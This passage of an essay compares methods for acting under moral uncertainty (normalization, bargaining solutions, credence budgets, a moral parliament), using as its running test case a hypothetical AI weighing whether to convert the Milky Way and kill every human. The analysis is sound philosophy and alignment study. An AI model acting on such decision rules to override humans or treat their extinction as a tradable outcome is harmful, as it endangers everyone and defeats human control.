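In the second row, eight billion deaths are negligible beside the 10^30 in the fallback, as under range normalization. In the third row, the frontier runs only from full conversion to sparing the Milky Way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two opposed options the solution is a lottery weighted by credence.

The method in the last row protects humans at any credence in H, because conversion would be worse than the fallback under H. But it gives every theory the same veto. If the AI had a one in 10^30 credence that untouched galaxies are sacred, it could not convert any of them.

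Greaves and Cotton-Barratt base their case for the Pareto frontier on an example in which Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, divides his credence equally between utilitarianism for all species and utilitarianism for humans only.

| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
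| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research should not affect his choice among the other three options. When the research is not an option, range normalization gives the disease project 1.2 and the other two 1.0. Adding it increases the range on the first theory from 10 to 70, and cash wins by 0.571 to 0.557. The Nash solution has the same fault if the fallback is the worst value on each theory, since cash then wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. If the fallback comes from the frontier alone, it is 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and the disease project wins with or without the research.

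Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that an agent that prefers normalization can make the same repair by measuring the range or variance along the frontier. This is clearly an improvement for Abdullah. For the AI, it removes the 10^30 victims from H's scale, but it also removes "leave the universe as it is" from U's, because converting everything outside the Milky Way is just as good on H and much better on U. The range of U shrinks to one galaxy and the threshold rises to one half. The Milky Way was a small part of U's range only because that range included an option that neither theory recommends. If the AI has any credence in a theory that favours an untouched universe, that option returns to the frontier, and U's range again covers all the galaxies.

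### Deciding one question at a time

Nash bargaining also depends on how much an agent decides at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of extinction or to help homeless people.

| Jenny's choices | Value on utilitarianism | Value on common-sense morality |
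|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, she tosses a coin for each under the Nash solution, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision and takes the fallback from the frontier, she lets two people die and reduces the risk of extinction, which is worth 9 on both.

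An AI that decides about the Milky Way separately from other galaxies is in Jenny's position. Suppose the fallback is 0 on both theories. The Milky Way can either go to U or keep humans alive, and the solution keeps them alive with a probability of only 1%. If the AI decides about all 20 billion galaxies together, it keeps them alive for certain. Nobody can work out every decision of a lifetime in advance, so decisions have to be divided up, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the lack of a reliable way to do this as a serious fault. MEC avoids this problem if the scale is fixed and the issues are separable.

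The other main objection to the Nash solution is that, when theories are linear, it treats splitting a charity budget 50–50 as exactly as good as tossing a coin for the whole sum. Most people who like to split their donations would not accept the coin toss. For the AI, giving humans 1% of the galaxies would be no better than a 1% chance of giving them everything and a 99% chance of killing them all.

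In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the abstract of the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open which is better. The later view seems fairer, because their two complaints about bargaining must be weighed against its proportional division between linear theories, which no normalized sum provides.

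### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Another bargaining solution, due to Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, keeps the fallback point but also uses each party's best possible outcome. It gives every party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. In its usual form it ignores credences, so two linear theories would each get half the universe even if the agent thought one was a hundred times more probable.

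Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution spares the Milky Way in the test case, since that gives almost the full gain on both theories. But it reacts to options that the agent would not choose. Suppose U and a linear H have equal credence and a fallback of 0. Both bargaining solutions divide the universe in half. The AI then learns that humans could never use more than half the galaxies. Nash's solution stays the same, because it had not selected any of the lost options. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution changes because H's best case is now half the universe. It gives humans a third of the universe and U two thirds, so that each theory gets two thirds of its best case.

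### Dividing resources by credence

An agent could give each theory a budget instead of using a normalization formula. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores an approach in which imagined agents, one for each theory, receive the decision-maker's resources in proportion to credence and then bargain with each other. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor whose theories disagree only about which charity deserves her money. On one plausible proposal, she gives 60% of it to global health if she has 60% credence in the theory that favours global health.

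The AI would assign 200 million galaxies to H. Because this method uses no scale factor, that budget doesn't depend on whether the AI could create hells or kill 10^30 people. It also stays the same if the AI discovers a use for the galaxies that is vastly more valuable according to U.

But a budget protects people only if it covers the place where they live, and a division by quantity might put the solar system in U's share. Trade can solve this. On U one galaxy is as good as another, so the agent for H could offer two distant galaxies for the Milky Way and leave both theories better off. To keep only the solar system, it would need slightly more than one star system to trade, so a credence of about 10^−22 would be enough. A rule that H's budget must be spent on H's aims would have to count this trade as spending. If the rule instead required the agent to use its galaxies where they were,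 the budget could go to human settlements on the far side of the universe while the AI converted the Earth.

Dividing the AI's resources by credence still depends partly on the option set, because the result changes with what counts as its resources. Suppose the AI controls one planet, has 0.2 credence in H, and could spare humans by leaving them half the planet. H's share is only a fifth. If future galaxies also count, the agent for H can promise a few of them in exchange for the other 30% of the planet, and humans survive. If only present resources count, humans die unless they can manage on a fifth.

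Theories that favour extinction also receive budgets, so an agent for such a theory could bid for the solar system to destroy it. If neither side has any other use for its budget, the side with the higher credence wins, so even a large credence in H would not make humanity safe.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) described the parliamentary model, which he developed with Toby Ord, as a metaphor that gets things roughly right. An agent imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021) work out a specific version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Delegates may negotiate, trade votes across motions, and propose compromises. Each then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote.

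They give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams and favours the linguine, and 10% in one that counts all animals and favours the curry. The remaining 20% is in a ban on pork, which allows either of the other dishes. If the parliament's delegates for the ban vote for linguine and nobody makes a deal, the pie has a 40% chance, the linguine 50% and the curry 10%. Adding a fourth dish that no theory recommends doesn't change these chances, because it gets no votes. Listing the pie twice splits its votes but leaves the total chance of pie at 40%. In this respect, the parliament depends less on the available options than variance normalization does.

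Vote trading could save humanity. Suppose the AI's parliament has a separate motion on each galaxy. Without deals, H's delegates have a 1% chance of winning each one, so humans probably die, and about 200 million of the other galaxies escape conversion for no good reason. H's delegates can offer to vote for conversion everywhere else if U's delegates vote to spare the Milky Way. U's delegates lose one galaxy and gain about 200 million, so they should accept. They gain from the deal whenever the credence in H is above 5 × 10^−11, which would give H one delegate in a parliament of 20 billion. Range normalization gives the same threshold with a satiable H.

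The result now depends on the agenda, as it previously depended on the option set. H's delegates can win the Milky Way only by trading their votes on other galaxies. If the only motion is whether to convert the Milky Way, they have nothing to trade, and humanity has a 1% chance of keeping it. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense and the norms of decision theory to settle which motions come up, without trying to include every possible one. Their parliament, like the other methods, takes the decision as given and convenes when the decision arises. If an AI holds its vote on Earth before it can reach any other star, its delegates would need to be able to trade votes in future sessions, and there would have to be a way to enforce those trades.
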